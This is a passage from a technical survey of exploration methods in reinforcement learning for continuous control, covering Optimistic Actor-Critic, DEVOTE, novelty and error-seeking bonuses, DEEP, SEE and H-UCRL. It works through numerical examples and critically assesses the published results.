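
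Ciosek and colleagues describe a second inefficiency, directional uninformedness. A Gaussian policy tries actions on both sides of its mean equally often, although earlier policies have usually explored one side already. For example, if a policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean has moved from 0.3 to 0.1, the agent has already tried many actions around 0.2, but half of its actions will still fall on that side of the mean.

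### How OAC chooses an action

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), which Ciosek and colleagues built on SAC, addresses both problems with a separate behaviour policy. At every step, it recalculates this policy from the two critics and the target policy, a Gaussian with mean μ_T and covariance Σ.

1. Estimate the uncertainty. OAC treats the critics' disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. The average estimate is μ_Q = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2, and the standard deviation is σ_Q = |Q₁ − Q₂|/2. The usual minimum of two critics equals μ_Q − σ_Q.
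2. Form an upper estimate, Q_UB = μ_Q + β_UB·σ_Q. Ciosek and colleagues' tuning gave β_UB = 4.66. If the critics estimate 40 and 43, the minimum is 40 and the upper estimate is 41.5 + 4.66 × 1.5 = 48.5.
3. Replace the upper estimate with a straight-line approximation around the target policy's mean. Only its slope there, g = ∇ₐQ_UB(s,a) at a = μ_T, matters for what follows.
4. Limit how far the behaviour policy may move. OAC requires its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target policy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to be at most δ.
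5. Choose the Gaussian with the highest average upper estimate within that limit.

The last step has an exact solution. The average of a straight-line function depends only on the mean of the distribution, so changing the spread would use up some of the permitted divergence without raising the average. The behaviour policy therefore keeps the covariance Σ, and the limit becomes

½(μ − μ_T)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ_T) ≤ δ

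At the best mean, the slope g must point in the same direction as the gradient of this constraint, Σ⁻¹(μ − μ_T). The shift μ − μ_T is therefore a multiple of Σg, and making it as long as the limit allows gives

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

The agent samples its action from a Gaussian with this mean. The critics still learn from the minimum, and the target actor from a lower estimate. The upper estimate can affect them only through the data the agent collects. This protects OAC from the overestimation that an optimistic training target would cause.

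The limit on divergence is meant to keep those data useful. Liu, Liang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning with Analogous Disentangled Exploration*, warn that behaviour and target policies with different goals can diverge so far that extrapolation error makes learning fail. Their method keeps the two policies related by using one network for both, with random inputs for the behaviour policy and zeros for the target policy.

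### How far does OAC move?

With a single action dimension, Σ is σ² and the formula simplifies to

μ_E = μ_T ± √(2δ) · σ

OAC shifts the policy's mean in the direction given by the sign of the slope. However steep the slope is, the shift is always the same number of standard deviations, 6.86 in the main experiments. A policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts by 0.69, but one that has collapsed to 0.001 shifts by only 0.007. OAC therefore explores well beyond a moderately narrow policy but can't restore exploration once the policy has fully collapsed, so it still needs SAC's entropy bonus to keep the policy from becoming too narrow.

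With several joints, a joint whose standard deviation has collapsed shifts even less. Suppose the upper estimate is equally steep for two joints with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01. The product Σg weights each joint by its variance, so the wider joint shifts by 0.68 and the narrower one by 0.007, which is less than one of its own standard deviations.

A shift of 6.86 standard deviations is large, although Ciosek and colleagues say the limit keeps the behaviour policy close to the target policy. Two Gaussians that far apart overlap by only about 0.06%, so the agent rarely takes an action its target policy is likely to choose. This could have caused the kind of extrapolation error that harms passive learners, but in Ciosek and colleagues' comparison of individual runs, OAC was about as stable as SAC. On Ant, a broad range of shifts worked well.

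They also describe a version with a deterministic behaviour policy. It moves a fixed distance along the slope of the upper estimate, whatever the policy's spread, so it would keep exploring even if that spread collapsed. They report only an example experiment with it.

In all versions, OAC uses only the slope at the current mean. At the lower peak of the two-peak task, even a good upper estimate might slope away from the higher peak, and OAC would then move in the wrong direction.

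### Results on MuJoCo

Ciosek and colleagues compared OAC with SAC, TD3 and DDPG on five tasks. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, the hardest of them. With four training updates per step, OAC reached an average return of 5,033 ± 147, about 10% higher than SAC's 4,586 ± 117 (ranges are 90% confidence intervals), although the researchers had not tuned OAC's settings on that task. OAC also took no longer to run than SAC.

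Results on the other tasks were mixed. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant, had the best final performance on Hopper, and matched SAC on Walker2d. Returns on HalfCheetah varied too much between runs to rank the algorithms.

The comparison with SAC does not isolate the effect of optimism. Ciosek and colleagues tuned OAC on the four easier tasks but ran SAC with its published settings. On Humanoid, OAC's target networks also followed the critics more slowly. OAC also trained its target actor on a more pessimistic estimate than SAC does. If the two critics' estimates were 40 and 43, SAC would train its actor on 40, while OAC's main setting would train its target actor on 36.

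In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers kept the shift but calculated it from the lower estimate instead of the upper one, so the agent moved towards actions that had high values even by the lower estimate. This version did worse than full OAC on Humanoid, and slightly worse or equally well on the other tasks. The critics' disagreement therefore helped on Humanoid, the hardest task, but accounts for little of OAC's performance on the others.

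### When the critics agree on the same mistake

Errors that the critics share weaken OAC's upper estimate, just as they weaken the minimum. Suppose one critic is the quadratic curve fitted to the lower peak of the two-peak task, and the other is slightly flatter:

Q₁(a) = 0.6 − 7.5(a + 0.5)² and Q₂(a) = 0.6 − 7.0(a + 0.5)²

At a = −0.6, the two critics' predictions differ by only 0.005. At the higher peak, a = 0.6, they predict −8.5 and −7.9, so OAC's upper estimate with β_UB = 4.66 is −6.8. The true reward is 1, far above this "upper bound", and β_UB would have to be about 30 for the estimate to reach it. Both critics have the same general shape, so their disagreement is a poor measure of the error that shape causes.

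Bootstrapping from a shared target removes more of the disagreement. Suppose the two critics' estimates for the next action are 40 and 43, and the reward is 0.5. In SAC and OAC, both critics train towards a target that uses the lower estimate, 0.5 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.1. If each critic used its own estimate, the targets would be 40.1 and 43.1, and the critics would continue to disagree about the current action. With a shared target, uncertainty about what happens later does not carry back to the actions that lead there.

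Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that their two critics are trained on the same target, but cite the improvement on Humanoid as evidence that disagreement between them is still useful. Randomly initialised networks do tend to differ more where they have little data. But an agent that relies on this disagreement can miss actions that both critics undervalue, and actions that are useful only because they lead to unfamiliar states.

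### Can the agent learn how optimistic to be?

OAC uses the same degree of optimism throughout training, whereas Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP; Moskovitz et al., 2021) adjusts it. TOP also computes the value estimate as the critics' average plus β times their disagreement. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses between β = −1, which gives the usual pessimism, and β = 0, which removes it. If the return then improves, the bandit becomes more likely to choose that setting again. Unlike OAC, TOP uses the chosen estimate to train both the actor and the critics.

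This avoids the need for one setting that suits every task and stage of learning, but the bandit gets only one piece of feedback per episode. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this severely limits how many values of β the bandit can compare. In its experiments, agents learned Walker and Ant best with moderate pessimism, which the bandit failed to find. An immediate improvement in return was a poor guide to how efficiently the agent was learning overall. This is a version of the exploration problem, because a setting that makes the agent try informative but bad actions may lower the return now and raise it much later.

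The paper's alternative estimates the current bias in the critics' values after every update and adjusts the pessimism to cancel it. This made learning more stable than the bandit did, but it is meant to correct the values rather than to explore. Neither approach helps where the critics all make the same error, because both work by scaling the disagreement between critics, which is zero there.

### Acting on one plausible critic at a time

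Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, uses uncertainty in another way. The agent keeps a collection of value functions plausible given its data, draws one at random, and acts as if it were correct. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimated value of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If these uncertainties are normal and independent, the second action will look better in about 16% of draws. If further trials reduce its standard deviation to 0.3 and leave the estimate at 4, that falls to about 0.1%, so exploration decreases as the agent learns, without needing a schedule.

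Ordinary action noise does not depend on what the agent could learn later. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) argues that an action can be worth taking even if it brings neither reward nor immediate information, provided it leads to a state where the agent can learn something. The paper calls taking such actions deep exploration. For example, a robot that has always avoided leaning might benefit from leaning because it could then practise recovering. Under posterior sampling, if the robot draws a value function that assigns a high value to leaning, it can follow that function for a whole episode, long enough to lean and then recover.

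The simplest version for neural networks trains an ensemble of critics on different random samples of the data and picks one for each episode. The designer can add a fixed, random function to each critic to keep them from becoming too similar.

Langevin Monte Carlo produces varied critics by adding noise to the training of their weights w:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(η/β)·ν

Here L is the critic's loss, η the learning rate, ν a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and β a constant that controls the amount of noise. The last term adds noise to ordinary gradient descent, which keeps the weights moving randomly around the best fit. The more precisely the data determine a weight, the less it strays, because the loss rises more steeply on either side and the gradient pulls the weight back faster. In a linear model, a weight with four times as much data strays about half as far.

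*Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (Ishfaq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought this method to continuous control. Noisy updates can stay near one good fit for a long time and miss others, so the researchers also used parallel tempering, which runs versions with different amounts of noise. They also trained the critic on artificial state-action pairs from a diffusion model. The algorithm matched or outperformed the main model-free algorithms on continuous-control tasks. This result supports the combination as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, since better training data could improve a critic even without better exploration.

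### DEVOTE: keeping uncertainty where data are missing

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied why methods based on uncertain value estimates work on some tasks and fail on others. They found problems with how uncertainty extends beyond the data, how bootstrapping carries it back through time, and how well the networks keep learning as the uncertainty changes. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, includes a remedy for each problem.

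The uncertainty estimate starts from a fixed random function g of the state and action. A second network, c, learns to cancel g on the agent's data, so g + c is close to zero there. Where the agent has no data, c has not learned to cancel g, and any remainder in g + c indicates that the action is unfamiliar. DEVOTE averages the results from eight such random functions.

This works only if cancelling g at familiar points does not also cancel it elsewhere. Earlier methods usually used a randomly initialised neural network for g. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such networks were close to straight lines in a one-dimensional test. Cancelling a straight line at two points cancels it everywhere, and in the test the estimated uncertainty vanished in the gaps between clusters of data, even though the predictions there were poor. The same happened with an ordinary ensemble of ten separately trained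 networks. Giving critics separate targets is therefore not enough to make their disagreement a reliable measure of uncertainty.

DEVOTE instead builds g from many cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly g varies. The correlation between values of g a distance d apart is about exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Cancelling g at one point therefore has almost no effect on points more than a few length scales away.

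The researchers tested this on eight ordinary regression datasets, removing the middle third of one input's range from each. They measured how often a badly predicted point in the gap received a higher uncertainty than a point like the training data. With random waves and a short length scale, this happened 84% of the time, compared with 75% for random networks and 73% for an ordinary ensemble. But the ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the prediction error than the waves' did (0.30 against 0.18).

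### DEVOTE: carrying uncertainty back through time

The next difficulty comes from bootstrapping. If a critic is the sum of a trainable network f and the random function g, ordinary training fits f as though the reward were

r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

This has the same form as potential-based shaping, with random numbers as the potentials. In principle it doesn't change the final values, but in practice f has to learn the task reward through a lot of noise.

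DEVOTE gives the two jobs to separate networks. A base critic b learns only from the task reward, and a novelty critic n learns how much unfamiliarity the agent can reach in future. Their targets are

- base critic: r + γb(s′,a′)
- novelty critic: γ( |g + c| + n )(s′,a′)

The absolute value prevents positive and negative remainders from cancelling. Suppose an unfamiliar state lies 100 steps ahead and has a remainder of 0.5. With DEVOTE's discount factor of 0.998, it adds 0.998¹⁰⁰ × 0.5 = 0.41 to the novelty value of the current action. The agent can therefore head for an unfamiliar region even if every action along the way is familiar.

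To test a version of the separation that kept the signs of the remainders, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained pole swing-up policy and trained only its critics. With ordinary training, uncertainty was almost the same in common and rare states. With separate training, it fell in states the policy visited often and stayed high elsewhere, and the predicted values were closer to the returns measured by running the policy. On the cheetah task, the separation improved the uncertainty estimates only at longer length scales. Better uncertainty estimates did not remove extrapolation error, since both kinds of critic still predicted values poorly in some rarely visited states.

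### DEVOTE: networks that stop adapting

As the agent explores, unfamiliar regions become familiar, and the actor's target shifts to other regions. Neural networks that train for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to learn new ones. One symptom is an increase in dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed this in a U-shaped maze without rewards. An agent explored the first arm, but its networks failed to track the novelty signal into the other arm, and the agent stopped making progress with much of the maze unexplored. The share of dormant neurons grew throughout training.

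DEVOTE counters this with soft resets. At fixed intervals, it replaces each weight θ with (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀, where θ₀ is a new random value. With λ = 0.5, the agent reached the other arm, and stronger resets generally led it to visit more of the maze. Some moderate resets removed nearly all the dormant neurons without producing good exploration, so dormancy explains only part of the failure. DEVOTE resets the novelty critic and the exploring actor but not the base critic, so the agent can keep what it has learned about the task.

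The complete algorithm has two actors. One maximises the base critic and serves as the target policy. The other collects all the data and maximises

b(s,a)/S + β( n + |g + c| )(s,a)

together with an entropy bonus. S is a running measure of the range of the base critic's values, which makes it possible to use β = 1 on every task. Unlike OAC, DEVOTE sets no limit on how far the behaviour policy may depart from the target policy. It also drops the minimum of two critics, relying on normalised networks and a different critic loss to control overestimation.

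### Two dense rewards that lead to a dead end

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE on two tasks in which a dense reward teaches a useful skill and then stops helping.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal on the far side of a wall. Its reward at each step is its speed towards the goal, minus small penalties for large actions, bad posture and contact forces. It also earns a one-time reward of 2,500 for coming within a metre of the goal. The speed reward is negative when the robot moves away from the goal, so it leads the robot straight to the wall and discourages going around it. If the goal is 4 metres ahead, walking 2 metres sideways increases the distance to it by 0.47 metres. The humanoid in Conti and colleagues' enclosure faced the same kind of trap.

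In PickAndPlace, a robot arm starts with a cube in its grip and must carry it to a point 67.5 cm to the side and 30 cm high. The dense reward rises with the cube's height up to 15 cm and doesn't depend on its sideways position. Holding the cube up earns at most 1 per step, or 250 in a full episode, while bringing it within 5 cm of the target earns 1,250 at once. Large actions carry a penalty, so an arm that has learned to lift the cube loses reward when it moves the cube around in search of the target.

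In five runs of 40 million steps each, DEVOTE achieved the highest return on both AntMaze and PickAndPlace and reached the goals earlier than the other methods. Those were ordinary SAC, posterior sampling with an ensemble, random network distillation (RND), and a method that rewards uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. All used the same SAC base. RND was the only one of these four to solve AntMaze, but on PickAndPlace it moved the cube through a smaller part of the space than SAC did.

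The experiments are good evidence that an agent can use a dense reward to learn a skill and then explore beyond it. But both tasks combine the dense reward with a large, rare one, and their designers placed the trap deliberately. The researchers also chose DEVOTE's length scale separately for each environment, from four candidates, after preliminary runs. In tests without rewards, the shortest scale (1) was best in a simple maze and the longest (7.5) was best for the cheetah, probably because a rapidly varying function is hard to cancel in many dimensions, even in familiar states. They did not compare DEVOTE with OAC, so the results do not show how much DEVOTE improves on simpler optimism.

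Removing parts of DEVOTE in the tests without rewards showed that the most important remedy depended on the environment. Soft resets mattered most in a spiral maze, where the unexplored region kept moving. For the cheetah, the random waves and the separate novelty critic mattered more.

### What do the guarantees assume?

Theorists have proved that optimistic actor-critic algorithms learn efficiently under strong assumptions. In *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026) assume that the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in a list of features φ(s,a) that the agent knows in advance. The value of every policy is then linear in the same features, so the critic only has to learn the weights.

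Their proof splits the agent's regret into three parts: how far the actor lags behind the critic, how much the critic underestimates actions the best policy would take, and how much it overestimates actions the agent actually takes. An optimistic critic eliminates the underestimates. The overestimates shrink as the agent collects data on the actions it takes.

Lin and colleagues make the critic optimistic by training several copies with Langevin noise and using the highest estimate. The highest of many noisy copies is rarely too low, even if each copy is too low fairly often. If each copy had only a 16% chance of being above the true value, the highest of 20 independent copies would be above it 97% of the time. TD3 takes the lowest estimate instead. Lin and colleagues can train the actor on the highest estimate because their linear assumption limits how far a critic's errors can spread beyond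 the data, which a neural network does not guarantee.

With a replay buffer, the number of episodes the algorithm needs to come within ε of the best return is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

(d_φ⁴ + d_φ²·dₓ) · H⁴ / ε²

where H is the number of steps per episode, and d_φ and dₓ are the numbers of features that the critic and actor use. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. With 10 features for each network, episodes of 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted error of 10, the expression comes to 11 billion episodes. The guarantee therefore describes how the requirement grows, and is no use as a forecast for a robot. It also assumes a finite set of actions, and actor features rich enough to represent the policies the critic recommends. If they are not, an additional error remains however much data the agent collects.

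In *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that the agent knows the features. Their algorithm learns the features as part of a model of the environment, and adds a bonus to the reward where it has little data on them. But they assume that the agent knows the reward function and that its set of candidate models contains the true one. The number of episodes in their bound grows with the square of the number of actions. For the Minitaur's coarse grid of 6,561 actions, that square is about 43 million.

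Huang and colleagues also tested a practical variant on continuous-control tasks. It adds the learned features to SAC and uses SAC's actor updates, so the guarantee does not cover it. The table gives final returns averaged over four runs.

| Task | SAC | With learned features | With features and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,081 | 2,701 | 1,910 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,994 | 6,152 | 6,454 |
| Hopper | 1,316 | 1,449 | 1,431 |
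| Reacher | −4.81 | −5.75 | −3.86 |

They describe the bonus as improving performance on Ant and HalfCheetah, but adding it lowered the average return on Ant by 29%. The standard deviation between runs was several hundred on both tasks, so four runs are too few to establish either the fall on Ant or the smaller rise on HalfCheetah. Most of the improvement over SAC on HalfCheetah came from the learned features without the bonus.

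## Do rewards for novelty or information help when the task reward is already dense?

Optimistic methods direct exploration by changing how an agent estimates values. A simpler approach is to add a reward for unfamiliar or informative experience and let an ordinary algorithm maximise the total. These exploration bonuses have helped agents in games where points are very rare. But when the task gives a reward at every step, the agent has to trade that reward off against the bonus, which can lead it away from behaviour that already works.

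### How a bonus biases the agent

The agent trains on the sum

r_total = r_task + β · r_bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. The classic bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. An average over N noisy trials has a typical error proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus makes up for the amount by which the estimate might be too low. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this form to early algorithms that used it to guarantee optimism.

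Suppose a robot has a familiar action that earns 0.5 per step and has almost no bonus left. With β = 1, a new action that earns nothing looks better until the agent has tried it four times, when its bonus falls to 1/√4 = 0.5. Four wasted trials per action matter little when there are only five actions. But the coarse grid for the Minitaur's eight joints has 10⁸ cells in a single state, and trying each cell four times would take about seven months.

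The agent takes longer to reject actions that are only slightly worse. If an action earns less than the familiar one by an amount g, the bonus outweighs the difference for about (β/g)² trials. With β = 1 and g = 0.05, that is 400 trials. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this to four, but an action that earns no immediate reward then has a bonus of only 0.1 after one trial, so the agent will abandon it at once, even if it leads to a state from which the agent could reach better rewards.

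Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can't just make the bonus fade faster, because the agent is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy only if the bonus shrinks more slowly than 1/N. The bias therefore lasts a long time and affects every policy the agent learns in the meantime.

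They also describe two problems that arise because the bonus changes as the agent explores. An agent that updates its policy only between episodes may find the most novel state and stay there for a whole episode, even though the state stops being novel after a few steps. A replay buffer makes this worse if it stores each bonus as it was when the agent collected the data. After 100 visits to a state, the current bonus is 0.1, but the stored bonuses average 0.19, so the agent still overrates the state's novelty.

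In continuous spaces the agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it needs a substitute for the visit count N. Pseudo-counts count a visit to a similar state as a partial visit. The random network distillation (RND) bonus that Yan and colleagues tested serves the same purpose. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a model to predict the features of the next observation and uses its error as the bonus.

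### Bonuses on games where reward is easy to find

The best-known evidence that bonuses can do harm comes from Atari games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added each of four bonuses (two pseudo-counts, plus RND and ICM) to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Earlier studies had often changed the learning algorithm and the amount of training along with the bonus, so it was hard to tell what caused an improvement.

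On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, while ε-greedy exploration did poorly. This advantage did not carry over to other games. On six more games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the exploration bonuses made no visible difference, and ε-greedy clearly beat them on Gravitar. On four games where exploration is easy, one of the pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on all but Seaquest, and RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy.

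Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them about as much on others. Researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, and doing so might favour excessive exploration, so Ali Taïga and colleagues also tuned two of the bonuses on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. The bonuses still gave no general advantage.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found the same with PPO in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. On 61 Atari games, PPO with an RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring PPO with the task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). They illustrated the cause with a small map that has a rewarding location at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects appear in new places every episode. The changing objects kept producing novel views, and the agent with the RND bonus did worse than the one without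 it.

Their remedy, EIPO, adjusts the weight of the task reward during training. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on

(1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, α rises. At α = 3, the task reward counts four times as much as at α = 0. EIPO outscored PPO without a bonus with probability 0.65. Chen and colleagues also report that on the MuJoCo tasks, EIPO matched or beat the better of PPO without a bonus and PPO with RND.

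A fixed schedule that gradually reduced the bonus performed worse than EIPO. In most games α rose during training, which shifts the balance from exploring to exploiting, but in some it fell. A game's exploration difficulty was also a poor guide to the right bonus weight. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a large RND bonus worked better there than a small one.

### A bonus that did little harm

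Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, tested whether their bonus reduced performance on tasks with dense rewards. Their agent stores views from the current episode in memory and receives a bonus when a network estimates that it could not get from any of them to its present view in a few steps. The memory empties after each episode, so the bonus does not fade as training goes on.

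Both tasks used three-dimensional levels and discrete actions. In one, the agent earned rewards for collecting keys and opening doors on the way to a goal. In the other, it collected good objects and avoided bad ones. The table gives average rewards over 30 runs.

| Method | Keys and doors | Collecting objects |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.8 | 9.41 |
| PPO with ICM | 20.9 | 9.39 |
| Episodic Curiosity, network trained in advance | 19.9 | 9.53 |
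| Episodic Curiosity, network trained during learning | 22.9 | 9.60 |
| Bonus for each new map cell, using true positions | 20.9 | 8.97 |

Savinov and colleagues conclude that their bonus did not significantly reduce performance. This holds for the version that trained its network during learning, but the version that trained it beforehand scored 13% lower than PPO on the first task, perhaps partly because the earlier training used some of the experience allowed for learning the task.

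Both tasks require the agent to move around, so a bonus for reaching new places probably encouraged the same behavior as the task reward most of the time. But the agent that received a bonus for every new map cell sometimes ran around too much and failed to collect all the good objects.

### When does a dense reward make a bonus unnecessary?

How often an agent receives a reward matters less than what the agent can learn from it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) separates the two by changing only the reward in a grid world with an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it must find the path by trial and error and remember it. The table gives success rates for RetNet, one type of memory network, with and without E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier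 in the episode.

| Task reward | No bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, for success only | 16% | 56% |
| Dense, for progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Dense, for re-entering known tiles | 7% | 55% |
| For success, with a small penalty for steps off the path | 0% | 55% |

The two dense rewards were about equally frequent, but the E3B bonus reduced success with one and greatly increased it with the other. When the reward taught the agent to follow the path, E3B lowered success for four of the five memory networks tested and left it almost unchanged for the fifth. A different bonus, NovelD, interfered less, probably because the agent receives it only on the first visit to an observation in each episode.

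The penalty in the last row did not change the best policy, since an agent that knows the path can avoid it. Yet every network tested without a bonus learned to stop trying, as cars do in Mountain Car. These experiments used discrete actions and required memory, so the effects may differ in size for robots. The distinction still applies to robots, because a reward for forward speed teaches a cheetah to run but not to get around a wall.

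### DEEP: separate policies for the task and for exploration

An agent can avoid much of the bias by learning two policies from the same replay buffer. One maximises the task reward alone and is the final policy, while the other seeks novelty. DEVOTE uses a separate actor for each, and Whitney and colleagues developed an earlier version of this approach, DEEP (Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies).

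The first demonstration of DEEP used a grid of 40 by 40 cells with a single goal. Each agent started with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, which gave it enough information to find the goal. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route and then stopped exploring. Adding a bonus to the task reward made the agent keep exploring, even in tests where it should have gone straight to the goal. DEEP explored far more than either agent during training but performed as well in tests as the agent without a bonus.

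DEEP measures novelty with a pseudo-count, N̂, and gives a bonus of 1/√N̂. Each past experience adds 1 to the count if it is identical to the one being evaluated and less if it differs, according to a bell-shaped function of the distance between the two. In the continuous-control experiments, the bell-shaped function was much wider for actions than for states, so the count depended mainly on how familiar the state was rather than on the action.

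For continuous tasks, DEEP learns the task policy with SAC and the exploration values with a form of Q-learning. It recalculates each bonus when it trains on the data, so the buffer holds no stale bonuses. It also updates the exploration values quickly and gives untried actions the highest possible value. Training the task policy this aggressively would be risky, but the exploration policy doesn't have to converge.

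The behaviour policy is the product of the two:

π_behaviour(a|s) ∝ π_task(a|s) × π_explore(a|s)

Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying each action's two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.33, 0.64 and 0.03. The agent mostly takes the second action, which is good for the task and fairly unfamiliar. It seldom takes the third, which is the most novel but looks bad for the task.

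With continuous actions, DEEP draws 64 candidates from the task policy and picks among them according to the exploration policy. This limits extrapolation error by keeping the data close to what the task policy would do, but it also limits how far the agent can explore. In the two-peak task, if the task policy is centered on the lower peak with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of 64 candidates would typically be about −0.27, far from the better peak at 0.6. DEEP therefore depends on SAC to keep the task policy broad.

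Even when the task reward is dense, a novelty reward can help an agent escape a local optimum if the better optimum is in a different place, rather than in a distant action. Whitney and colleagues tested their novelty-seeking method, DEEP, in a long hallway with two goals, each with a shaped reward around it. The goal near the start gave at most 0.1, and the one at the far end gave 1. SAC settled at the nearby goal, while DEEP found it and then moved on to the better one. In another version, the only goal was very small and close to the start, and SAC's random movements found it sooner than DEEP's broad search.

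### How much do DEEP's results say about dense rewards?

Whitney and colleagues compared SAC, SAC with a bonus added to its reward, and DEEP on four Control Suite tasks, with eight runs each. On the original tasks, adding the bonus made SAC much worse on two and no better on the others. DEEP did as well as SAC or slightly better on all four. They then made the tasks harder to explore by narrowing the range of starting states and, where necessary, making the rewards sparse. DEEP learned fastest on these versions, while adding the bonus helped SAC on two and hurt it on two.

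The paper offers little evidence for its conclusion that DEEP does not hurt performance on tasks with dense rewards, because only one of the four original tasks, walking, had a dense reward (for speed). The other three (catching a ball in a cup, reaching a target with an arm and turning an object with a finger) had sparse rewards. They were easy to explore because episodes began in a wide range of states, sometimes with the goal already achieved.

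The comparison is better evidence for separating the policies. The researchers also trained separate critics for the task reward and the bonus, but used a single policy to maximise the sum of the two critics' values. This never outperformed adding the bonus to the reward, so separating the critics alone was not enough to improve performance.

Separate policies protect the final policy from the bonus, but during training the agent still gives up reward whenever it takes a novel action that is worse than its usual one.

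### SEE: looking for errors in the critic

Novelty has no necessary connection with the task. Griesbach and D'Eramo instead reward the exploring policy for finding transitions that the task critic predicts badly. Their method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE), uses the size of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its one-step target:

r_explore = | r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) |

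If the critic estimates an action's value at 38 but the estimate based on the reward and the next state's value is 40.1, the exploring policy receives a reward of 2.1, the difference between them. As the critic learns, this error shrinks and so does the reward. Three design choices are meant to keep learning stable.

If the exploring policy collected all the data, the data might include few results of the task policy's own actions. At each step, SEE therefore takes one candidate action from each policy and chooses between them at random. Each policy's critic estimates how much better that policy's candidate is than the other. SEE halves both advantages and chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to the exponential of its halved advantage. For example, if the task action is better by 0.5 in task value and the exploratory action is better by 1.5 in expected error, the agent takes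 the exploratory action with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%.

**Seeking the largest error.** SEE trains its exploration critic towards the larger of the current error and the discounted value of the next action. An ordinary critic would add up all future errors, which favours long episodes. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode with an error of 2, while wandering for 50 steps gives an error of 0.1 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted errors from wandering add up to 3.95, so a policy trained with an ordinary critic would avoid the goal. Under SEE's critic, wandering has a value of only 0.1, so the exploring policy heads for the goal.

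The errors change as the task critic learns, so SEE gives the exploration critic an extra input that describes the task critic. This input consists of the task critic's values at 16 artificial state-action pairs, and SEE adjusts these pairs during training too.

### SEE with dense, sparse and exploration-adverse rewards

Griesbach and D'Eramo added SEE to SAC and TD3 and used the same settings for dense, sparse and exploration-adverse rewards. SEE helped most with exploration-adverse rewards and least with dense ones.

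There were exceptions. SEE did not improve performance on Hopper with any kind of reward. It did help SAC on Swimmer with a dense reward, but the researchers suspect this was because both agents used too low a discount factor for that task. In a sparse-reward version of a task where a robot arm moves a block, episodes sometimes began with the block already on the target. All the agents therefore received some reward, but only SAC with SEE learned from it.

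The researchers also replaced each design choice in turn, using ten runs per version. Replacing the mixed policy with strict alternation between the two policies reduced performance the most. The maximum rule had less consistent effects, reducing SAC's performance on the pendulum and TD3's performance with sparse rewards. TD3 with SEE used no action noise, and its weaker results suggest that random noise can help even an agent with a separate exploration policy.

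SEE roughly doubles the computation. Griesbach and D'Eramo did not compare it with other directed exploration methods, and an agent acting at random could occasionally reach each goal in their tasks. The results therefore show that SEE makes SAC less sensitive to the kind of reward, but they do not show that seeking errors works better than seeking novelty.

### H-UCRL: optimism about a learned model

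An agent can also explore where it is unsure how its actions will move its body. It trains several models to predict the next state and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) used such an ensemble of five networks in H-UCRL (Hallucinated Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning).

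H-UCRL adds no bonus to the reward. When it plans, it assumes that the next state will be the most favourable one the models consider plausible:

s′ = μ(s,a) + β · σ(s,a) · η, with each part of η between −1 and 1

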